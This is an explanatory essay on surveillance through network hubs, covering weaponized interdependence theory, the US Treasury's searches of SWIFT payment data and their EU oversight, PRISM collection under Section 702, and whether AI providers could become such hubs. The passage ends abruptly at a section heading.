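# Surveillance through network hubs and what a dominant AI provider could learn from users' queries

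## How control of a network hub gives a view of others' affairs

Surveillance through a network hub is the collection of information about people, firms or states through an intermediary they all use. For example, banks send one another payment instructions through a shared messaging service, and ministries and private citizens keep their email with a few internet companies. Users join for ordinary reasons such as price and convenience, and usually nobody set the intermediary up for espionage. Yet whoever runs it, or has the legal power to give it orders, can learn things about its users that would otherwise take many spies to find out. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) named this advantage the panopticon effect, after the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a few guards could watch every inmate.

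Two American programmes are the best-known cases of surveillance through a network hub. In one, the US Treasury searches records from SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In the other, PRISM, intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from internet companies. Companies that run advanced AI models may be a newer kind of hub, since governments and businesses now send them source code, contracts and internal documents.

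### Why traffic gathers in a few places

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, computers or countries, and ties, which are any connections that carry money, messages or goods between two nodes. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. Suppose 100 banks need to exchange messages. If each has a private line to every other bank, they need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 lines. Every bank then has degree 99 and can observe at most its own 99 relationships. If the banks all connect to one switching centre instead, they need only 100 lines. Each bank then has degree 1, the centre has degree 100, and messages between all 4,950 pairs of banks pass through the centre, where its operator can observe them.

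A hub is a node like that switching centre, through which a disproportionate share of the traffic passes. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, a review of the research that followed Farrell and Newman's article, notes that they have in mind betweenness centrality, which measures how far a node acts as a broker between others that have no direct tie. Degree alone does not quite capture this role.

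Farrell and Newman draw on network research and economics for several reasons why hubs form, besides saving on lines. Under preferential attachment, a newcomer is somewhat more likely to connect to a node with many ties than to one with few. Network effects make a service more valuable to each user as others join it. Economies of scale let the largest operator spread its fixed costs over the most customers. Central nodes also gain more information and experience than the rest, which attracts more partners.

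How much this concentrates a network depends on how strongly newcomers prefer the larger service. Suppose two messaging services have 60 and 40 members, and a hundred newcomers join. If they divide in proportion to existing membership, the totals become 120 and 80, so the leader's margin doubles but its share stays at 60 percent. With a network effect, each newcomer might instead choose the larger service with probability *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²), where *a* is the larger membership and *b* the smaller. That probability starts at 3,600 / 5,200, or 69 percent, and the leader's share is 65 percent once the hundred have joined. If total membership doubles twice more, with the probability recalculated before each doubling, the share rises to 71 and then 78 percent, solely because the service was larger to begin with. The exponent of 2 is arbitrary, but the leader's share would grow with any exponent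 above 1.

SWIFT grew in roughly this way. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a proprietary system that a competitor, the First National City Bank of New York, was trying to spread. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, Farrell and Newman report, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Along the way, the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to widen access, which brought in still more banks. Internet traffic has also become concentrated, although the internet's designers wanted no node to matter more than any other. Farrell and Newman cite a count that roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents.

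An established hub is hard to leave. A bank that dislikes SWIFT gains little by switching to a better service unless its correspondents switch too, and someone has to organise the joint move.

### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. In the panopticon effect, the state gains information through its access to the hub or its legal power over it. In the chokepoint effect, the state denies others the use of the hub or penalises them for using it. They call the use of either effect "weaponized interdependence".

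They distinguish this from older ideas of economic power. A country with a large market can threaten to close it, and a country that supplies another's gas can threaten to stop. Both threats work between two parties that deal with each other. Control of a hub also lets a state see dealings in which it has no part, such as a payment between two foreign banks on behalf of two foreign companies. This control is harder to escape, too. Drezner (2020) observes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a country can usually end its dependence on one partner more easily than it can leave a system that everyone uses.

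Control of a hub gave a view of others' affairs long before computers. Before 1914 Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, and the paperwork for much of the world's commerce passed through the City of London. Underwriters needed to know the ship, the goods and the route to price a policy on a cargo, so merchants of every nation routinely gave London this information. The historian Harold James, whom Farrell and Newman quote, concludes that this gave British military planners a "unique insight" into where strategic goods went and how to interrupt them. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and the historian Nicholas Lambert describes its extensive plans to use that position to wreck its enemies' economies. Germany responded by investing in wireless.

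A state needs two things before it can use a hub in either way. The first is physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, which most governments lack because the hubs of the modern economy sit mainly in the United States, with a smaller number in Europe and, increasingly, China. The second is a set of domestic institutions able to exploit the position. Laws must compel companies to hand over data, agencies must have the staff to make sense of it, and no rule or strong public norm can forbid the attempt. European privacy law, for instance, limits what internet companies may collect and store, so European governments have less data to request. A large market alone is not enough. In an interview for Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman pointed out that China and Japan both have big markets but in many areas lack the American kind of leverage over global networks.

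These two conditions lead Farrell and Newman to expect different outcomes in their two cases. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium and kept a copy of its records in Virginia, so the United States and its European allies each had jurisdiction over it. Together they had the institutions to extract data and to order exclusions, so Farrell and Newman expect both observation and cutoffs, as long as the allies agree. Only the United States has jurisdiction over the big internet companies. It can legally make them supply information but has no comparable means of making them shut other states out, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests anyway. Farrell and Newman therefore expect observation in this case, even without the allies' consent, but no cutoffs.

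The record fits the prediction fairly well. The Treasury got its data from SWIFT, the European Union and the United States together had Iranian banks expelled from it in 2012, and American agencies drew heavily on the internet companies while leaving foreign states connected. The prediction fits less well with 2018, when SWIFT again disconnected Iranian banks, under threat of American sanctions and against the EU's wishes. The allies' agreement mattered less than the prediction implied. Farrell and Newman call the two histories a "plausibility probe", which is a fair description, because they already knew how both had turned out and the same state did the watching in each.

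### The liberal view, and the theory's critics

Farrell and Newman argue that the important networks of globalisation became more centralised as they grew, and that the imbalance lasted. Their theory challenges the liberal tradition of international relations, which holds that states depend on each other and that a state that exploits this dependence damages itself. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted only as a first approximation that the United States was the hub of many networks. They expected different issues to have different hubs, and they expected asymmetries to fade as other countries built the missing connections. Anne-Marie Slaughter described the world as a web with many paths between any two points, in which influence comes more from working with others than from power over them.

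Stuster thinks this makes the liberals sound more naive than they were. He points out that Keohane defined cooperation as a process that uses discord to bring about mutual adjustment, and coercion through networks could count as one of its rougher stages. The objection is fair as intellectual history, but it doesn't address the claim about concentration. Drezner's explanation of the same optimism is less flattering. He says scholars knew that networks could favour one state but weren't worried because that state was the United States. Slaughter herself wrote in 2009 that the state with the most connections would be the central player, and that America had the edge.

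A more damaging criticism is that Farrell and Newman write as if the firm that owns a hub will do what the state tells it to. Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, tested that assumption on undersea cables. A consortium of 48 telecommunications companies, many of them wholly or partly state-owned, built the transatlantic cable TAT-14, which went out of service in December 2020. The cables that have replaced its generation increasingly belong to companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, which have their own interests, plenty of money and less need for any one government's goodwill. Gjesvik concludes that a state can now exploit the cable network only with corporate support. Farrell and Newman have conceded that their original account neglected the agency of firms.

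Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, build on Gjesvik's distinction between networks that converge on a few places and networks that converge on a few owners. In the second kind, a government loses some control because the firm can put its next data centre in another country. But the firm still has a home country, and American law can reach data that an American company holds abroad. A company that resists may slow its government down or limit what it gets, but it cannot easily escape the law.

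Lehdonvirta and colleagues object that the theory was made for a world with one set of hubs. They counted the large cloud-computing sites of the three biggest American and three biggest Chinese firms in October 2023. Of the 316 sites in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and China, 219 were American and 97 Chinese. Trade explained part of the pattern, and security explained more. Countries with a history of military disputes with one of the two powers tended to host the other's sites. A shift of one standard deviation on the conflict measure cut the odds that a given site was American by about a third. Taiwan imports far more from China than from the United States but hosts only American sites. With 37 cases the estimates are imprecise, and they lose statistical significance once the model allows for other differences between countries. Still, they suggest that governments,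 at least where they have a choice, consider who might exploit a hub when deciding which one to join. The 2019 article predicted that states would look for alternatives but did not explain how they would choose one.

It is unclear how much this power achieves. Drezner warns that commentators call almost anything "weaponized", a complaint that Farrell and Newman share in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, their 2021 reply to critics. He also finds that control of a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely, but not much more likely to succeed. In *Network and Structural Power*, Drezner (2026) later went further and argued that Washington overestimates its power and weakens it by using it. He offers Russia as a warning, because its gas pipelines seemed to give it great power over Europe until the war of 2022, when Europe found other suppliers.

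Most of that evidence is about cutoffs and only partly applies to surveillance. A bank that loses access to SWIFT knows at once, and its government can start looking for a substitute, but a bank whose messages a foreign treasury is reading may not find out for years, and until it does it has no reason to leave. Drezner suggests in a footnote that the panopticon effect may be an exception to the poor record, since better information helps a state aim its efforts.

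### Whether an AI provider is a hub

An AI provider is an organisation that runs an AI model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it. A prompt is everything that the user or the user's software sends to the model, including attached files, code and documents. The provider's computers run the model on the prompt, a step called inference, and return the output. Several companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If one of them succeeded well ahead of the rest, a large part of the world's intellectual work might pass through its machines.

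According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, and nearly every other state reaches such AI through programming interfaces and cloud services. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses network theory to describe the industry as a web of organisations in which those upstream affect everyone downstream, including the final user. Control by two countries is different from control by one company, though, and the forces that made SWIFT a near monopoly apply unevenly to AI. A bank needs the messaging service that other banks use, but a law firm loses little by using a different AI model from its clients. If AI concentrates further, the likelier causes are economies of scale and the experience a provider gains from its users. Drezner notes that people still dispute how strong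 the network effects of American technology are.

An AI provider also differs from SWIFT in its network position. SWIFT passes messages between other parties, a role that betweenness centrality measures, while an AI provider is the destination of the prompts it receives. The theory still covers the provider, because Drezner's own example of the panopticon effect is Google inferring an epidemic from people's searches, and a search engine is also a destination. But the provider can see different information. A payment message records a transaction that somebody has already decided on, whereas a prompt may contain the deliberation beforehand, with the draft contract attached.

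An AI provider does not need a monopoly to observe its users' affairs. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, gives the usual rule for chokepoints, which is that a foreign party can cut off supply if it controls the only channel, but nobody can if there are several. If three AI providers each had a third of the market, none could deprive a country of AI, because the country could switch to another, but each could still read the third of the traffic it handled. A ministry that divided its work among all three would reveal part of it to each.

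Whether an AI provider is a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense therefore depends on how many states and firms come to rely on the same few companies, and on which governments have power over them. What the provider would see depends first on what users send it and how much of that it keeps.

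## How the US Treasury obtains and searches SWIFT payment data

The information a state can get from SWIFT depends on what banks write in their messages and how long anyone keeps them. SWIFT carries messages between banks, not money. When a company in Lyon pays a supplier in Karachi, its bank sends a message asking another bank to credit the supplier, and the banks settle through accounts they hold with one another, an arrangement called correspondent banking. *Global networks of money and information at the crossroads*, a study of how SWIFT and correspondent banking work together, treats information about transactions as fundamental to the flow of money across borders.

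A customer payment message contains the date, currency and amount, the payer's name and account number, the banks along the route, the recipient, and often free text such as an invoice number. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the US Treasury also finds addresses, branch locations and occasionally bills of lading, which describe shipped cargo. A few years of such messages would show which companies trade with each other, on what scale, and when a supplier loses a customer.

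Banks used to send these instructions by telex, and the BBC's *Why is the world's financial plumbing under pressure?* describes how complicated it was to keep the messages secure and accurate. SWIFT replaced telexes with messages in fixed formats that computers could process, and it kept copies. European data protection authorities found in November 2006 that it held each message for 124 days at two operating centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. The centres held identical records so that either could take over if the other failed.

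This precaution exposed SWIFT to American law because the Treasury could subpoena the records in Virginia. It would have struggled to make a Belgian cooperative send the same records from Belgium.

### Refusal, subpoena and exposure

Farrell and Newman recount that governments fighting money laundering sought SWIFT's records in the 1990s. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a telecommunications carrier and not a bank, and that investigators should ask the banks whose customers had made the payments. SWIFT already had its American centre by then, so the United States had jurisdiction over the records for years before it had the will and the legal means to demand them.

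Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) and began serving SWIFT with administrative subpoenas, which are binding orders that an agency can issue without a judge's prior approval. SWIFT complied, and the program stayed secret from the public for almost five years.

Eric Lichtblau and James Risen exposed the programme in the *New York Times* on 23 June 2006. They reported that SWIFT's executives had grown uneasy about an emergency measure with no end date, and had considered pulling out in 2003. Senior American officials preserved the Treasury's access by persuading them to stay, and accepted tighter controls that let SWIFT's own representatives stop a search. This fits Gjesvik's view that a state needs some cooperation from a hub's owner.

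European data protection authorities concluded later in 2006 that SWIFT had broken EU privacy law. The company continued to present itself as neutral. Heath (2024), in *Neutrality and Governance in a Weaponized World*, quotes its chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, comparing it to the internet in October 2012: "we connect everybody and we do not listen in on the conversation". That may well have been true of SWIFT's own staff, but by then the company had been sending copies of payment data to the US Treasury for a decade.

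SWIFT also rebuilt its network to process messages in two zones from 1 January 2010, one in the European Union and one in the United States. From then on, it no longer kept a copy of all European traffic in Virginia. The Treasury now needed Europe's consent to keep receiving messages stored there, so the EU and the United States made an agreement, which entered into force on 1 August 2010.

### From the monthly request to deletion

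The agreement applies to messages stored in the EU. The Treasury can obtain messages stored in the United States under American law alone, and its analysts search both sets. Most of the searches involve neither the EU nor its residents. European and American officials review the arrangement together every few years, as Article 13 requires. The sixth review, apparently the latest the European Commission has published, covers 1 December 2018 to 30 November 2021.

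The Treasury first requests four weeks of messages, normally once a month. Under Article 4 it must specify the categories of data it wants, explain why it needs them to fight terrorism and make the request as narrow as possible. It may not ask for data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for ordinary euro transfers. The Treasury narrows a request by type of message and region of the world, not by suspect. Its analysts support the request with recent examples of terrorist threats, lawyers check it, and the director of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions, gives final approval. Requests in the period averaged 136 pages.

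Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy of each request and checks whether it meets the requirements of Article 4, with advice from its data protection officer. It verified 33 requests in the three years and took an average of two days for each. According to the Treasury, Europol has never found that a request failed to meet the requirements. Once Europol confirms a request, SWIFT must deliver the data.

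SWIFT then hands over every message of the requested types from the requested regions. The Treasury takes 17 percent of all message types, but its share of traffic could be very different because a handful of types may carry most payments. The number of messages is secret. The Treasury argues that detailed figures would let terrorists work out which types and regions to avoid.

Under Article 5, analysts may search this bulk set only if they already have information or evidence that gives reason to believe the subject has a link to terrorism or its financing. The software won't run a search until the analyst enters this justification, and it aborts any search that might return more than 10,000 leads. It runs on a standalone system with no connection to other databases, and it logs who searched for what, when and why.

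Article 5 also bans data mining and any other automated profiling or computer filtering. An analyst may look up a named person or an account number but may not ask the computer to find everyone whose payments resemble those of a known terrorist. Analysts can still trace connections by hand. A search for one suspect shows who paid that suspect or received money from them, and the analyst can then search for one of those people if there is reason to think that person is also linked to terrorism. Treasury analysts used the data to map networks in all ten examples they showed the reviewers in 2022.

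The overseers largely decide how far such a trail may run. Under Article 12, SWIFT employs several of them and the European Commission appoints another, and they sit at the Treasury with the power to block any search. In the review period they checked all 29,807 searches, most as they happened and the rest within a working day. They asked questions about 697, mostly as routine auditing, and blocked 114, or 0.38 percent. About half of the blocked searches had terms that were too broad, a misspelt name or two swapped digits in an account number. In the other half, the subject was too far removed from terrorism. The low blocking rate could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient, and we cannot tell which from the numbers alone. But the second group of refusals shows that the overseers sometimes judged a search's connection to terrorism as well as its wording.

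When an analyst finds something relevant, the Treasury can pass it on as a lead, which is a summary of one financial transaction. Article 9 covers leads the Treasury volunteers to European authorities, and Article 10 lets those authorities request a search. Article 7 restricts the recipients to counter-terrorism, police and public security bodies. They may use a lead only to guide an investigation, and a prosecutor who wants to use the payment in court must obtain the evidence again through ordinary legal process. The member state concerned must normally agree before a lead about an EU citizen or resident goes to a country outside the EU, either case by case or through a standing arrangement.

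Under Article 6, the Treasury must delete messages within five years of receipt if no search has brought them up. Its system has done this automatically since January 2018. The Treasury reported one lapse, which it found in September 2020. A copy of raw data from March and April 2015 had survived a change of storage. Analysts could not search the copy, and the Treasury deleted it a week later while auditors observed. The five-year limit is far longer than the 124 days that SWIFT had kept the same kind of message, so the records outlast SWIFT's need for them.

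The retention rules leave a bigger gap for messages that an analyst has opened. The agreement calls these messages "extracted" and sets no fixed time limit on keeping them. It requires only that the Treasury keep them no longer than a specific investigation or prosecution requires. Analysts look at most of these messages for a few seconds and close them. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them, and during the three years the Treasury identified no extracted data that needed deleting. It was working on software to return unused messages to the five-year pool.

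The remaining safeguards depend on individuals coming forward. The Treasury must publish information about the programme (Article 14), and anybody can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether it has respected their rights (Article 15). They can also ask for their data to be corrected or erased (Article 16) or seek redress (Article 18). But Article 15 gives nobody a right to learn whether their own payments are in the set, and few people will contest a search they have no way of finding out about. The Treasury received no requests under Articles 15 or 16 in the review period, and it had never received a claim for redress under Article 18. In 2017 it rejected the first administrative appeal it decided, explaining that it could say only that the agreement's rules had been followed.

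### What the searches produce

European authorities have become heavy users of the programme. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2019) and its 2022 successor contain the figures for the last three review periods.

| Period | Months | European requests for searches | Requests per month | Leads in reply | Leads per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
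| March 2014 to December 2015 | 22 | 192 | 8.7 | 8,998 | 47 |
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 35 | 402 | 11.5 | 70,991 | 177 |
| December 2018 to November 2021 | 36 | 508 | 14.1 | 47,845 | 94 |

The later document gives a slightly lower count of leads for the middle period, 70,439. Of the 508 requests in the last period, 262 produced leads, 202 produced nothing, and 44 did not go ahead because the overseers had too little evidence of a link to terrorism. The Treasury points out that even an empty result can help an investigator, since it may mean the suspect avoids banks. The Treasury also volunteered 66 reports containing 10,884 leads. Searches of all kinds fell from 1,115 a month to 828, partly because Treasury staff worked from home during the pandemic.

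Each lead in these totals is one transaction, so a single suspect who makes small transfers every week can generate hundreds of leads. After the attack in Vienna on 2 November 2020, for example, the Treasury supplied 237 leads connected with the dead gunman.

The Irish investigation Operation Picnic shows how payment records can contribute to an arrest. Investigators suspected a network in Ireland, Turkey, Pakistan, Lebanon and Uzbekistan of financing al-Qaeda. The suspects sent money through ordinary banks but used relatives' accounts, so searching one bank's customer list for their names might well have missed them. Irish authorities requested a search under Article 10. The Treasury could search in one place for payments that crossed several borders, while the Irish police would otherwise have had to approach banks country by country. Matching messages could supply names, account numbers,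 amounts and dates, and the Treasury sent back what it found as leads. By the time of the review, 11 people had been detained or arrested and the investigation was still open.

The European Commission does not explain which of the 11 the police would have missed without the leads. The other published successes lack the same explanation, including a Hungarian case in which two members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party went to prison. The agencies that run or use the programme choose the examples. The Treasury does not track how investigators turn leads into evidence, and says it could not. It sent 262 replies that contained leads, and European feedback singled out 15 of them as having provided significant ones. Many European investigators never send feedback, so the true number is probably higher.

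The data also help the Treasury decide whom to cut off. Over the same three years, the Treasury drew directly on them for six terrorism designations, which freeze a person's assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. In December 2019, for instance, it used the data to designate a network of money launderers for Hizballah in Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In these cases the panopticon effect supports the chokepoint effect, as Drezner's footnote suggests it would.

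### The dispute over bulk transfer

The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196. Many members objected that SWIFT would hand over data in bulk, giving the Treasury payment records for huge numbers of people who were not suspected of anything. Some European businesses worried that these records would reveal their customers and prices to a foreign government.

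The revised agreement added controls. ARMA in Europe's *EU US sign SWIFT terror finance deal* (2010), relaying a Deutsche Welle report, describes a plan to post an EU official to the Treasury and have Europol check requests for data. Parliament consented in July 2010. The agreement still allowed bulk transfers, whose defenders argued that SWIFT could not pick out one person's messages, so the searching had to happen elsewhere.

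Article 11 of the agreement between the EU and the United States allowed for a European system that would search the data in Europe and reduce the bulk transfers to Washington. The Commission studied the idea and decided in November 2013 not to propose such a system. Europe thus continued to benefit from the American searches without paying for its own system, but it remained dependent on the United States for them.

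Europol's role in verifying American requests drew criticism from the start. In March 2011 the body that then supervised its handling of personal data reported that the first requests were nearly identical and too abstract to verify properly. Europol had approved them all, partly based on oral briefings. The requests have since become much more detailed, but Europol is a police agency with an interest in the leads, and it asked for 52 searches of its own in the latest review period. The Commission responds that only a police agency has the expertise to judge claims about terrorist threats, and that Europol must keep its work on leads separate from verification. This is a reasonable argument for consulting Europol, but a weaker one for letting it make the decision.

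A more serious dispute began in September 2013, when Brazilian television and *Der Spiegel* reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for intercepting communications. The documents listed SWIFT's network among the NSA's targets. According to *Der Spiegel*, the agency had several routes to the data, including reading the printer traffic of banks that used SWIFT. If so, the United States was also obtaining SWIFT data outside the agreement it had negotiated, without the oversight that the agreement provided. On 23 October 2013, Parliament voted by 280 to 254 to call for the agreement to be suspended. Parliament itself had no power to suspend it, and the Commission, after consulting the Americans under Article 19, declined to propose suspension and said it had found no sign of a breach.

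The Treasury gave an assurance in 2013, and repeated it for the sixth review, that since August 2010 the United States has not collected payment messages "from the Designated Provider" in the EU, meaning SWIFT, except as the agreement allows. The European Commission extends this assurance to all American departments and agencies, but the Treasury's written reply covers only the Treasury. Neither version covers messages that the NSA takes from a bank or from a contractor that connects banks to the network. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published files indicating that the NSA had broken into EastNets, which provides such connections in the Middle East. EastNets denied it. If the files are genuine, the NSA could read SWIFT messages without taking anything from SWIFT, and the assurance would still be literally true.

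The Commission and the Treasury defend the programme mainly by its results. They call it a "key and efficient instrument" for tracing terrorists and their supporters. In a joint report of November 2013, they concluded that a retention period under five years would deprive investigators of significant insight. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the US executive branch, examined the programme in 2020. Its chairman called the programme thoughtfully designed and valuable, but the board also recommended clearer written guidance for analysts and a larger role for privacy experts.

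These endorsements deserve some weight, since the reviewers saw classified cases. But the Commission negotiated the agreement it reviews, and the Treasury reads each draft before publication to remove anything secret. The reviewers also regard a political judgement on the agreement as outside their task, so they can confirm that officials follow the rules without deciding whether the bulk transfer is justified.

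### How law built the view

Economics explains much of why banks gathered on one network. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, examined the role of law in SWIFT's history and found that legal interventions at critical points made the network usable for surveillance. Heath names four legal processes: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. Heath's definition of law includes rules made in many places besides parliaments.

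Herding seems to mean legal pressure that drives users towards the same network. The European Commission's monopoly ruling, for example, was meant to protect competition but also brought more of the world's payments into a single archive. Enclosure seems to mean the rules that keep traffic inside a bounded system that one operator controls. SWIFT's members own the network, agree to its terms and send their messages through it in confidence, so the records build up in one place where a single order can reach them.

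Records are legible if an outsider can make sense of them. Fixed formats helped make SWIFT's records legible, and two changes after 2001 gave the Treasury's analysts more information to find. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told countries to make banks attach the payer's name and account number to transfers. In 2009, SWIFT introduced a message format that shows the customers behind certain payments between banks, which had previously carried only the banks' names.

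Jurisdictional politics is the contest over whose law governs the data. Examples include SWIFT's refusals, the Virginia subpoenas, the move to two zones and the 2010 agreement. These events also show that a government can lose legal reach over data. When SWIFT changed where it stored its messages, a large body of data moved beyond the reach of a plain American subpoena, and for a few months the Treasury had to negotiate for access it had previously been able to order.

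Heath's account corrects the impression that a hub grows through market forces and a state then discovers it. But like Farrell and Newman's two histories, it looks back from a known outcome, so it cannot establish whether the Treasury would have managed without one of the four factors. Legibility, for instance, may have been helpful but not necessary, since even a message with a missing name gives an account number.

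### Uses beyond terrorism

There is no public evidence that the Treasury has used the data for anything but investigating terrorism, but the evidence that it hasn't is weaker than the reviews suggest. In the sixth review, the European team checked 20 searches and found no violations, though some details were withheld because investigations were under way. If one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no violations 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The overseers check every search, which is much stronger protection, but they rely mainly on the analyst's justification, and nobody outside sees their reasoning.

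Outsiders would also struggle to trace misuse. When the Treasury shares information from the programme with a foreign counterpart, it generally does not say where it came from, except in its reports to Europol. The Treasury sent 132 reports to countries outside the EU during the period, and the European reviewers did not receive a list of those countries.

The meaning of "terrorism" is also uncertain. Article 2 defines it as violent or dangerous acts meant to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country, and support for such acts. The United States has been applying the word more widely. According to the Government of Canada's *G7 Financial Crime Call to Action Update*, Canada and the United States designated certain transnational criminal organisations as terrorist entities in early 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that the American counter-terrorism strategy of May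 2026 focuses on drug cartels and also targets "violent left-wing extremists". The United States had already designated four European groups, including Germany's Antifa Ost, as terrorist organisations in late 2025. AML Intelligence (2026) reported that the Treasury would make nonprofits and charities a major focus.

A group that the United States designates as terrorist does not automatically meet Article 2's definition of terrorism. A cartel that murders for profit may fall outside the definition, while one that murders judges to frighten a government probably falls within it. The Treasury does not need Europol's approval to obtain messages stored in the United States. In one published case, after its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, the Treasury added three jurisdictions to its requests to follow racially or ethnically motivated extremists.

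Searches about political groups and charities also strain a safeguard in Article 5, which calls for special care with data that reveal religion or political opinion. The Treasury told the sixth review that it knew of no case of extracting such data. Yet in the same period it supplied 681 leads for an investigation of Hizballah fundraising through seven Islamic charities in Europe. A donation to an Islamic charity at least strongly suggests the donor's religion, so the Treasury must be reading the safeguard narrowly. A donation to an antifascist group would likewise reveal the donor's politics. The Commission publishes no breakdown of searches by type of suspect, so Europeans cannot tell whether the Treasury has begun to look for such donations.

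## How PRISM collects data from internet companies

Under PRISM, an American intelligence agency first picks a foreign person or organisation to watch, and an internet company then hands over that target's communications. The Treasury, by contrast, takes SWIFT's messages in bulk and looks for suspects afterwards. A target's communications contain much more information than payment records, because people keep years of letters, drafts, photographs and files with companies such as Google and Microsoft.

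PRISM's legal basis is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. The section wrote into law parts of Stellarwind, a secret programme that the Bush administration started after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials now call PRISM "downstream collection" (Fortune, 2023). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but an earlier court approval allows collection to continue until March 2027, so the agencies still follow the section's procedure.

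### From the court's approval to the analyst's search

The process begins each year when the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, each describing a category of intelligence the agencies want. They attach rules for choosing targets, searching the collected data and handling information about Americans. The court's eleven federal judges usually hear only the government's side. They examine the rules and the agencies' record of following them, but do not approve individual targets. The government filed its 2025 renewal on 17 January, according to the court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), and the court approved it on 18 March.

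Analysts choose the targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, lists three conditions. The target must not be a "U.S. person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. The agency must reasonably believe that the target is abroad. It must also expect the target to have, receive or send foreign intelligence information. A foreign company or ministry can meet all three conditions even if nobody suspects it of a crime. The analyst records the facts behind the choice, and Justice Department lawyers later review every NSA targeting decision.

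Suppose an analyst wants to know the plans of a foreign energy ministry official who uses an American email service. The official's email address becomes the selector, the identifier for that target's communications. "Tasking" the selector means putting it on the list for collection. A selector has to be an address, number or account that the target uses, so an analyst cannot task a word such as "pipeline".

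The email company will already have received a directive, a written order to assist the government. It can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, it risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Yahoo fought an order under a forerunner of Section 702 and lost in 2008. A company that complies is legally protected from claims that it improperly disclosed its customers' messages.

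The FBI sends selectors to the companies and receives the results, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in its first study of the programme in 2014. The company supplies messages to and from the account. Leaked NSA slides also list stored files, photographs, video calls and login records among the data collected. In the example, the analyst could read the official's earlier correspondence as well as new messages.

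The NSA receives all PRISM material and may generally keep unreviewed communications for five years. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can receive portions. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations, which were about 3 percent of all targets in 2025.

Analysts can then search the stored communications by address, telephone number or the name of a person or company. A search collects nothing new, and each agency can search only its own store. The analyst needs a specific factual reason to expect foreign intelligence in the results. Because a search covers many targets' messages at once, it can also return information about people and firms that no agency has targeted. For example, a search for a Korean shipbuilder might return the energy official's messages to it about a tender for gas tankers, even if the shipbuilder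 has never used an American email service.

When an agency circulates a report, it normally replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person", but officials who need the name can ask for it. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities on request in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on attempted hacking of American infrastructure. The masking rule does not cover foreigners. Reports can also reach allied governments. *The Guardian* reported in June 2013 that GCHQ, Britain's agency for intercepting communications, had produced 197 intelligence reports from PRISM material in the year to May 2012.

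### Company servers and undersea cables

PRISM became public on 6 June 2013, when *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. On one slide, the NSA described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Both newspapers took this to mean that the agency could freely access the companies' servers. The companies denied this, and the *Post* soon softened its account.

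The companies were right on this point. The Oversight Board found that they are legally compelled to send the government the communications of particular selectors. Google said at the time that it usually delivered data by secure file transfer or by hand. The slide's wording was probably meant to distinguish data that comes from companies from data that the NSA takes off cables. How the companies supply data matters because a company that answers requests knows which accounts the government wants and can go to court, whereas an agency with free access could look at anyone without leaving the company a record. Users benefit less, since the company may not tell them about the request.

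Section 702 also authorises collection from the cables, which officials call upstream collection. The NSA compels the telecommunications companies that run the internet's main lines to help it filter passing traffic for its selectors. Upstream collection can pick up messages that never reach an American email company, but encryption may make them unreadable. Internet companies can often supply readable copies of the encrypted messages they handle because they have to decrypt them to store, sort or display them. If only the sender and recipient hold the keys, PRISM yields much less.

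Other NSA programmes did take data without asking the companies. In October 2013 the *Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, under a programme called MUSCULAR, which operated outside Section 702. The companies responded by encrypting those links. Readers who confused the two programmes could easily conclude that Google had lied about PRISM.

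### How much the programme collects

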